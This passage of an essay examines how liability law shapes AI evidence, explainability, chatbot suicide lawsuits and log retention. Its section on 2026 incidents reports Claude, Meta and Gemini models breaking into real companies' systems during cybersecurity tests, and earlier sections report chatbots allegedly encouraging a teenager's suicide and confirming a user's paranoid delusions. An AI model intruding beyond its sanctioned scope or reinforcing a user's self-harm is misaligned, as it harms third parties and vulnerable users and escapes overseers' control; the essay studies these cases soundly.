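Both doctrines apply to AI developers as they do to any other company. The interviews covered only cybersecurity, so the claim that AI developers will use the doctrines in the same way is conjecture.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide and the family sues. The conversation is a fact, so privilege would not cover the developer's log of it. Safety tests from before release resemble Premera's audits, and a court would probably order the developer to hand them over. The family is least likely to get the explanation that engineers produce afterwards, when they rerun the conversation and look for what in the model or its training caused the reply. If lawyers commission that work, the developer may be able to withhold it, or the engineers may never write it up.

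Investigations of AI incidents may turn out differently. A developer's own staff usually understand the model best, and they need detailed findings to retrain it, so lawyers may struggle to keep the results within a small group. Some AI companies have also published reports on their own incidents. And the family would have a better argument for overcoming work-product protection than most breach victims, whose experts can repeat the analysis from the logs, because the family's experts could not repeat tests on a model they cannot run. However, a judge could respond by giving those experts access to the model instead of the developer's report.

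*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), a later paper by two of the study's authors, discusses a California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. An earlier bill, which was vetoed, relied more on liability. The reporting duty applies whether or not anyone sues, but its value still depends on how frankly companies write.

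Others hope that insurers will do better with AI than they did with hacking. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision. It also proposes a shared database of incidents. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, but the proposal addresses the right problem, because an insured company that needs the payout has a strong reason to write the report.

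Breach reports given to cyber insurers could still be thin. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had squarely decided whether sharing a report with an insurer waives privilege, so a cautious lawyer would give the insurer as little as the policy allowed. To get full reports, insurers would probably need the law to let companies share them without waiving privilege.

To make payment conditional on seeing a report, insurers would also have to cover AI-related damage. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies.

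## Explainable models in medicine and lending

After an AI incident, a company's lawyers can influence whether anyone records why the model failed. They have less influence over a system that gives reasons with every answer. A developer can build such a system from an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up points, or it can add a second program that explains a complex model's outputs after they are produced, which is called post-hoc explanation.

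Babic and Cohen point out in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that choosing an interpretable model sometimes means accepting a less accurate one. Liability gives a developer a reason to accept lower accuracy if explanations reduce what it owes, as may be the case for medical software, or if the law penalises it for giving no reasons, as in American lending.

### Moving liability to the doctor

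*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary diagnostic systems. The "Oracle" gives the doctor only a diagnosis, while the "AI Colleague" also justifies its diagnosis as precisely as a human doctor would. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient may have a claim against the doctor or the hospital, and may also have a product liability claim against the manufacturer. Doctors are usually liable only for negligence. In much of Europe, hospitals are liable under contract and often have to prove that they took care.

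A doctor who follows a mistaken Oracle has a good defence, because the system reached the same conclusion and gave no reasons to check. The manufacturer may then bear part or all of the loss, whereas a doctor who overrules a correct Oracle bears the loss alone. Suppose the Oracle is right with probability *p*, and a doctor who follows it when it is wrong pays a share *s* of the loss. On the model's assumptions, following it is cheaper for the doctor whenever *p* is above *s*/(1 + *s*). A doctor who would pay half the loss therefore has a financial reason to follow any system that is right more than a third of the time. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients.

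With the AI Colleague, doctors lose their defence for following a wrong diagnosis. They can read the system's reasons and should notice when those are bad, so they are liable for following a wrong diagnosis as well as for rejecting a right one. The manufacturer is then liable mainly for false explanations, where the stated reasons do not match how the system reached its answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that once a system is accurate enough to be certified, its manufacturer should care more about explanations than about further accuracy.

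To illustrate their formulas with invented figures, suppose each error costs $1 million, the system is right 70% of the time, its explanations are perfect, and the doctor's diligence is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an Oracle, if the doctor and the manufacturer split the loss equally, each expects to pay $150,000 per case. With an AI Colleague, a doctor who checks the reasons expects to pay $174,000 and the manufacturer nothing. The total falls by $126,000 because the doctor catches more than half of the system's errors, but the doctor expects to pay $24,000 more. A hospital that pays its doctors' damages might therefore prefer the Oracle, unless the manufacturer lowered the price of the AI Colleague or agreed to cover some claims.

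Wei and colleagues chose these formulas without data, and some of the results are odd. For example, they imply that a perfectly diligent doctor with perfect explanations still misses 30% of the errors of a system that is 70% accurate. They also imply that middling explanations help little when a system is very accurate. If the system is right 95% of the time and scores 0.5 for explainability, only doctors with a diligence above about 0.95 gain from checking its explanations.

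Real explanations may also make errors harder to catch. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions with AI advice. In some situations, adding explanations may have done more harm than good because the explanations were too persuasive. A doctor persuaded this way would take on the manufacturer's liability without getting better at spotting the system's mistakes.

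The manufacturer also gains from explanations only if patients would otherwise have made it pay damages. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that proving a defect in an opaque system can be so hard that the patient sues the doctor or hospital instead. They cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 European countries between 2000 and 2016. Software that misses a tumour may not even count as defective, since it is debatable whether such software is unsafe or merely performs badly. If a manufacturer is rarely sued, opacity already protects it, and explanations could give patients evidence they now lack. Opacity would protect it less where courts presume a defect because the technology is too complex for the patient to prove one, as new European rules allow.

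### Experiments with mock jurors

Researchers have so far had few real judgments on medical AI to study and have mostly had to rely on invented cases. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) reviewed 559 American federal court opinions in which AI played a role. They grouped medical AI with other technologies that each made up less than 5% of the cases. Most malpractice suits go to state courts, so the federal figures understate the number of disputes.

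For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

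*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | Germans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
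| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In 2020, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was very large, at 1.14 standard deviations. But doctors who rejected that advice also gave an unusual dose, so the gap combines two effects. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of the AI's support more clearly. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if they had overruled the AI to give it, and the difference was the same for doctors who gave the unusual dose.

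By 2023 both differences had fallen to about 0.4 points among Americans. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held, but the AI's support helped the doctor only a third as much. Public attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated accepting standard advice 0.72 points higher than rejecting it.

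These results support the claim that following an AI's advice protects a doctor, at least when the AI recommends standard care. The experiments did not test whether an explanation removes that protection, because they varied the advice and the doctor's decision but not the reasons the system gave.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes another experiment, in which more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who failed to see a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if an AI system had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%.

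Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When jurors learned that half of the system's alarms were false, the share finding the radiologist liable for missing the flagged bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share fell to 34.0% for the bleed and 56.4% for the cancer among jurors told how often its all-clear results were wrong, 2 Minute Medicine reports. A radiologist facing a lawsuit therefore has good reason to want the manufacturer's test results, which are development records, and perhaps less need for an explanation of the particular scan.

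All of these participants read short written scenarios. They heard no opposing experts and, unlike real jurors, did not deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

### Keeping the AI's output on file

If a hospital keeps the AI's output, the record helps a patient who sues when the system flagged something the radiologist missed, and may help the radiologist when the system missed it too. The manufacturer's interests are roughly the reverse, because a record of a correct alarm shows that its product worked, while a record of a missed tumour could support a claim against it. Liability therefore gives neither the hospital nor the manufacturer a consistent reason to keep every result. As in the model of log-keeping, a hospital whose staff often overlook correct alarms has the most to gain from keeping no record.

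Knowing that a record exists may also change a doctor's diagnosis. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions. They had no AI the first time, but in later sessions they saw results that supposedly came from AI systems. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these results wrong. Before one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that the hospital would delete them.

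Wrong results from the supposed AI caused many errors, whether or not the results would stay on file. When it called four X-rays with cancer normal, radiologists missed 33.0% of cases if the result would stay on file and 26.7% if it would not, compared with 2.7% without AI. The difference between 33.0% and 26.7% could easily be chance. When it called eight healthy X-rays abnormal, radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up scans 86.0% of the time if the result would stay on file and 80.5% if it would not. The researchers suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when there is a record of the disagreement.

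The experiment is weak evidence for deleting anything. Only five radiologists remained in the analysis, so the difference in follow-up scans amounts to about two readings out of 40, and nobody in the experiment could be sued. Deletion would also deprive injured patients of important evidence.

Changing when the radiologist sees the AI's result may be a better answer. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on a later experiment in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist still called the scan normal. Some participants were told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. Others were told that the radiologist had done a double read, interpreting the scan alone and then again with the AI's result. Fewer sided with the patient after a double read, although 53% still did, according to Radiology Business' *Medical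 malpractice and AI*. A radiologist who wrote down the first opinion would then have evidence of independent judgement. The hospital would reduce its liability by keeping more records, but each scan would take longer.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give their reasons for refusing credit, at least on request, whether or not doing so helps them in court. The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", according to the regulation quoted in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024). A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score. An applicant who sues over a violation can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A class of applicants can recover at most $500,000 in punitive damages,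 or 1% of the lender's net worth if that is less.

Lenders usually meet the requirement with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "too many recent missed payments". With a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, they can find the codes by subtraction. The official commentary on the regulation lets a lender compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. These invented scores show that the choice can matter:

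| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 145 |

The applicant's main problem is payment history, with a shortfall of 20 points, when compared with people who only just passed, but debt, with a shortfall of 25, when compared with all applicants. A lender could honestly give either answer, but neither shows the applicant how to get the loan, since raising payment history to 70 would still leave a total of only 120. Under the commentary, a lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

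Explaining a lending decision is harder with a complex model because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. A common method, SHAP, divides the gap between the applicant's score and a typical score among the factors by averaging each factor's contribution across many combinations. The result depends on which typical score the lender chooses and on how the method treats factors that usually go together, such as income and debt.

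Some lenders therefore constrain the model itself. They may limit it to factors they can describe in plain words, or require that an extra missed payment never raises anyone's score. Without that second constraint, a reason code could cite missed payments that had raised the applicant's score. The credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network with such constraints in 2018. Constraints make reason codes more coherent, but a constrained network can still be too complicated for a person to follow.

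In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues the regulation, told lenders that they may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest phrase on the agency's sample form if that phrase does not describe the real reason. These circulars interpret the regulation rather than create the duty to give reasons, so withdrawing them would not by itself remove that duty.

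Lending is the best evidence that law can affect how companies design models, but that evidence is limited. Lenders already used scorecards when Congress passed the law in 1974, so the law did not create simple credit models, though it may have slowed the move to complex ones. Chung and colleagues regard the law as workable partly because it covers a narrow activity. A lender can choose from a short list of factors that both sides understand, but there is no comparable list for a chatbot's reply.

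### Explanations as evidence

A judge has more reason than an engineer to be suspicious of an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between people who share a goal, such as engineers fixing a model, and those with opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination. Since post-hoc methods can disagree, the bank can choose the explanation that suits it. It might say that the applicant would have got the loan with €10,000 more income, without mentioning that a different postcode would also have been enough. Both statements could be true, so checking the bank's explanation against the model would not reveal the omission.

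Babic and Cohen object to any use of post-hoc explanations to assign blame. We usually judge people partly by their reasons for acting, but a post-hoc method doesn't necessarily identify what produced the output. They call these methods "insincere-by-design". They propose either using an interpretable model, whose explanation is the actual calculation, or openly accepting a black box because it is more accurate.

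Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) are more optimistic in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, arguing that the law rarely requires an account of a model's inner workings. The legal question is usually only whether a particular factor affected the decision. An expert can change that factor, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. This test requires the stored inputs and the original model. It also requires care, because a model that never receives an applicant's race may infer it from shopping habits, and changing one field would not reveal that.

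The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bordt and colleagues also recommend testing a system's decisions directly, and rerunning a model with altered inputs is a kind of test. For a court, it matters most that someone other than the defendant chooses which tests to run.

An Australian case shows that a court can examine how an algorithm behaves while protecting the company's trade secrets. In April 2022 a court ordered the hotel booking company Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading customers about room rates. The dispute partly concerned how its algorithm chose which offer to show first. *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (Route Fifty, 2022) reports that the court set rules to protect Trivago's trade secrets and that both sides called experts on the algorithm. The regulator's expert did not have full access to the system but still produced compelling evidence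 about how it behaved.

Explanations matter less under some liability rules than others. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a defendant's reasons are irrelevant under strict liability, though they often matter in design-defect claims. Ramakrishnan argues that in negligence cases, courts can mostly judge a developer on its testing and accident rates rather than on explanations.

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that opacity will probably remain one of the most serious obstacles for victims trying to prove causation, even as developers adopt interpretable designs and post-hoc explanation methods. An overall error rate cannot show what happened to one patient, who could prove that a system misses one tumour in ten and still not know whether it delayed their treatment. A stored copy of the system's output would often settle that question more reliably than an explanation.

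### Spending on interpretability

Chung and colleagues predict that companies seeking to limit their legal risk will spend heavily on explainable models, even if those models are no safer or more accurate. Their prediction relied partly on a proposed European directive that would have made some defendants disprove causation, but the European Commission has since abandoned the proposal.

There is no good evidence that liability has increased spending on interpretability for large language models. Anthropic and other developers had interpretability teams before 2024, when families began suing chatbot makers over suicides, so those suits cannot be why the work started. Developers have other reasons to study interpretability, such as finding faults and detecting deception. Lawsuits may have increased the teams' budgets since, but showing this would require spending figures from before and after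 the suits, and a way to separate the effect of liability from the companies' rapid growth.

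## Suits against chatbot makers and investigations of AI companies

The suits over suicides began to attract wide attention with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intimate conversation with an invented persona on the chatbot app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had once employed the founders and had licensed the company's technology.

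In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam, 16, had died that April after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model.

Both cases concern gradual psychological harm, where theory predicts that companies will try hardest to avoid creating or sharing evidence.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

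In May 2025, Anne Conway, the federal judge in Florida hearing Garcia's case, let most of the claims go ahead and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A claimant who follows that distinction has to prove something about design choices, and the evidence for that is more in development records than in the conversation.

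The ruling is a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind courts in California, where the Raines sued. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will review the ruling in her case. The settlement also left untested her allegation that Google had considered the founders' earlier chatbot too dangerous to release.

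*Raine* is still pending. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy (2026) coordinated it with similar suits against OpenAI in the California courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. Lawyers filed four more in October 2026 and expect them to join the coordinated proceeding. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that these cases will rewrite product liability law for AI, but none has reached a verdict yet.

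One purpose of the coordination is to handle shared discovery. Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family ended the most likely route to its internal documents, but OpenAI could settle with the Raines and still have to give the same test results and emails to the other families.

### What the conversation logs can prove

Adam's parents found his conversations when they searched his phone. ChatGPT stores past conversations in the user's account, so a family that can unlock the phone may not need the company's help to read them. This makes the records much easier to get than those from a crashed Tesla are for its owner.

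The family's *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) also makes claims about records that a user cannot see. OpenAI's moderation system estimates how likely a message is to involve self-harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. But it gave a score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, whose meaning would have been obvious to anyone who had read the earlier messages.

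The lawyers present these scores as OpenAI's records from the time. But they published the scores before discovery could have produced much, so they may have generated them by running the messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have noticed, and OpenAI still holds the records of what it did notice.

That difference matters because real-time flags would be evidence that the company knew of the danger. In another case, over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that monitored conversations less would find this easier to argue, unless courts ruled that a careful chatbot maker would have monitored them.

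OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its answer to the Raines. It said that a "full reading" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it (Insurance Journal (2025)). The logs could support both sides, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers, but even a complete log can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

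OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material it cited publicly, according to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, which was less secrecy than the company had proposed. Discovery was also intrusive for Adam's parents because OpenAI requested footage of his memorial services and a list of attendees.

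### One week of testing or several months

The Raines' main claim about OpenAI's development records is that the company rushed safety testing to launch GPT-4o before Google presented a new model. They allege that Altman learned Google's presentation was set for May 14, 2024, and moved OpenAI's launch forward to May 13. To meet that date, they say, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, a figure they attribute to press reports, and Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. They also quote an unnamed employee who said OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The claim has since appeared in other suits, including *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a Canadian woman over her daughter's death.

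OpenAI points instead to its testing and to the safety scorecard it published. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an April 2025 account of its practices, states that more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries tested GPT-4o and had access to successive versions "for several months before deployment". OpenAI wrote this four months before the Raines sued.

Both accounts may be true. Some of the employees' complaints concern OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. The outside testers were a separate group. Testers could also have spent months with early versions and only days with the final one. Dated test reports would settle most of this, and either side might want to show them to a jury.

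They might also show that the time spent on testing mattered less than what was tested. The scorecard rated GPT-4o on cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. None of these categories covers what happens when a distressed teenager talks to the model every night for months, so extra weeks of the same tests would not have measured it.

The Raine family's best evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o comes from new results that OpenAI published in August 2025, when it released its next major model, GPT-5. GPT-4o had handled one category of self-harm requests correctly 100% of the time in tests that used a single message, but it scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages, and they accuse the company of concealing the danger. The inference is plausible, though the published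 figures do not prove it. The accusation of concealment is harder to accept, because the lawyers learned of the lower score from OpenAI.

The complaint draws on several other disclosures by the company:

- On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The lawyers call this an admission.
- OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow. By comparing versions, the lawyers argue that it replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the user talking, five days before GPT-4o's launch.
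- At a hearing in a copyright case two months earlier, OpenAI had explained how it trains ChatGPT to stop and refuse dangerous requests. The lawyers cite the transcript to show that it could have done the same for Adam.

Much of the case against OpenAI therefore came from material it had chosen to publish. If the company had never run the multi-turn test, the family's complaint would have been weaker, and OpenAI would have known less about a fault that affected many other users.

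OpenAI continued to publish such tests after this. Two months after the Raines sued, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported work with more than 170 mental health experts and a fall of 65% to 80% in responses that did not meet the company's standards. Publishing these results carried some legal risk. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the usual rule against using later improvements as proof of negligence does not extend to strict product liability. The Raines plead both negligence and strict liability, so they may be able to use the improvement as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

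The addendum is evidence against the simplest version of the avoidance theory. But it does not show that lawsuits caused the testing, because OpenAI had already said at GPT-5's launch that it was developing better measures of this kind. OpenAI also chose the standards itself, and a percentage reduction can look impressive whatever the starting level.

### When the company has the only copy

Families without access to the user's account are in a much weaker position. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate sued in California, in what is now one of the coordinated cases, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. A judge has let the federal suit continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming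 ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Soelberg had posted videos of some of his conversations online, but his family did not have the rest. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, a news roundup on Feedbagel, summarises an Ars Technica article on accusations that OpenAI was selectively withholding his logs. If the accusation is right, OpenAI insisted on the full history in *Raine*, where it thought the history helped its case, and withheld it here, as the theory predicts.

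OpenAI may have had a better reason, though. The account belonged to Soelberg, and a company should hesitate before giving a dead man's private conversations to his victim's estate without a court order. The accusation also dates from early in the litigation, before discovery was complete. OpenAI's response once a judge orders it to produce the logs will be better evidence of its motives.

Garcia described a similar problem at a Senate hearing in September 2025. She said Character Technologies had refused to let her see her son's final words, calling them confidential trade secrets. It is hard to see what competitors would learn from those messages, though a company may have legitimate secrets about how its model works.

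### Privacy and the copyright order

OpenAI normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and then erases it within 30 days. If Adam had deleted his conversations on the day he died, April 11, 2025, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased them by May 11, more than three months before his parents sued. Teenagers hiding something from their parents may well do this. (If a user runs a model with openly released weights, its developer has no log to begin with.)

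A court suspended this policy for several months in a separate copyright case. The *New York Times* and other publishers, which had sued OpenAI, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The order covered most ordinary accounts but exempted some business customers. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs ended on September 26.

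OpenAI's privacy argument was a good one, even though the company had an obvious interest in giving the publishers less evidence. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Hardly any of them will sue, and a permanent record exposes them to hackers, the police and opposing lawyers in a divorce. Some would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew OpenAI kept every conversation, much as pilots warned that they would speak less openly near a 25-hour recorder. These suits are partly about whether stopping would help or harm these users.

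Privacy is a weaker excuse for deleting conversations when the company chose the short retention period itself, especially if it has already trained on them. Privacy also does not explain why a company would delete its own moderation scores and its record of which model version answered. These records reveal less about users than the messages do, though they would prove little in court without the messages.

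Removing names can protect users in some cases. The judges in the copyright litigation later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, which was enough for the publishers to look for copied articles. But a bereaved family needs one identified person's whole history, so removing names does not help them.

A narrower rule might require a company to keep an account's data, under seal, once its system has repeatedly flagged a risk to life. The rule would leave most users' data unaffected and preserve the conversations that courts are most likely to need. But it would also store the most sensitive conversations for longest, and a company could avoid the duty by flagging fewer risks.

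### The break-ins of 2026

The chatbot suits concern products already on the market, but in the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed failures that happened during their own tests.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four incidents. British government testers reported a separate incident.

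Anthropic published its account of the cause and criticised its own product. Lawyers who handle data breaches would probably have advised against much of this, because a company whose systems Claude had entered could cite the configuration mistake in a lawsuit as evidence of carelessness. Still, Anthropic chose what to include, and outsiders cannot check its conclusions without the underlying logs.

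Other companies made similar admissions. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed such an incident. The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September. OpenAI made admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, soon confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked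 Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, and Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations would follow.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | The FTC begins its investigation |
| July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic discloses four incidents |
| August | Meta confirms an incident |
| September | Google confirms that its model entered companies' systems |
| October 14 | Eight states sue OpenAI, citing its admissions about Hugging Face |
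| Mid-October | The FTC confirms its subpoenas; the press reports the Commission's questions |
| Late October | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks |

The states' litigation is the clearest case of a disclosure being used against a company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the eight complaints quote OpenAI's admissions to support claims about "rogue" agents. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. But the break-ins are a small part of these suits, which deal mostly with harm to children and the collection of their data, and the states would very likely have sued anyway.

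The evidence about the FTC is less clear. The agency opened its investigation that summer, but public reports do not establish whether it did so before or after the first disclosure. The FTC's questions also go well beyond the break-ins. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. By early December, neither the FTC nor the Commission had announced a penalty over the incidents.

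The burden of an investigation should be weighed against what would have happened if the companies had said nothing. The systems belonged to other organisations, which might have discovered the break-ins and made them public. Regulators tend to treat a company more harshly when they learn of an accident from somebody else, as Cruise found. California also requires large developers to report some incidents to the state, and New York has passed a similar law, so the companies were not entirely free to stay silent. We know of no AI company that hid such an incident and was later caught, so we cannot compare these disclosures with a case of concealment.

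The disclosures do not seem to have earned much leniency either. None of the agencies has publicly promised to go easier on companies that report their own failures, as the FAA does for pilots who report theirs. Other developers could use Anthropic's account to check their own test systems, but only Anthropic bears the legal risk of having written it. Ramakrishnan considers liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse" for this reason, since society depends on developers to find and disclose risks that nobody else can find.

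### Safety claims as the basis of a suit

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Their examples include a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say OpenAI never fulfilled, and the minimum ages of 12 and 13 that it gave for its app. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026).

Deception claims give a company a reason to publish its bad results along with its good ones, while the families' suits give it a reason not to, because injured people can use the bad results as evidence that it knew of a danger. Publishing only reassuring results gives them less evidence but makes the company easier to accuse of deceiving customers. Given both kinds of suit, a cautious lawyer might advise publishing as little as possible, but AI developers have so far largely ignored that advice. They compete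 for customers and researchers who want to see test results, and regulators increasingly ask for them.

That could change after the first large verdict. Few of these suits have reached judgment, so developers do not yet know how a jury will treat a test like the one on which GPT-4o scored 73.5%. If jurors take it mainly as proof that OpenAI knew of the flaw, other companies will have a reason to leave the harder test out of their next report, or not to run it. If jurors are angrier that OpenAI did not run it before launch, testing earlier will be the safest course.

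## European Union law on missing evidence

American developers can only guess how a jury will treat a bad test result or a missing test. In the European Union, judges decide most civil cases, and lawmakers have tried to settle part of the question by telling judges what to presume when a company does not produce its evidence. Claimants need these presumptions because most EU countries have nothing like American discovery. European courts also rarely award punitive damages, so a damaging test report usually costs a company less there.

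The main law is a revised product liability directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write a directive into its national law, a step called transposition. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act, a safety law, requires some companies to keep logs.

### Early proposals on logs and strict liability

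Since 1985, an EU directive has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning those that lack the safety people are entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive gives claimants no right to see the manufacturer's documents, and lawyers long disputed whether it covered software.

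In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission proposed requiring producers to build logging into their technology where logs were typically essential for finding out what had gone wrong. If a log did not exist, or the company refused reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have proved.

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law imposing strict liability on the operators of high-risk AI systems, making them liable regardless of fault. They would have to carry insurance and pay up to €2 million in compensation for a death or injury. An operator was, roughly, whoever controlled the system's risks and benefited from running it. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they had taken care.

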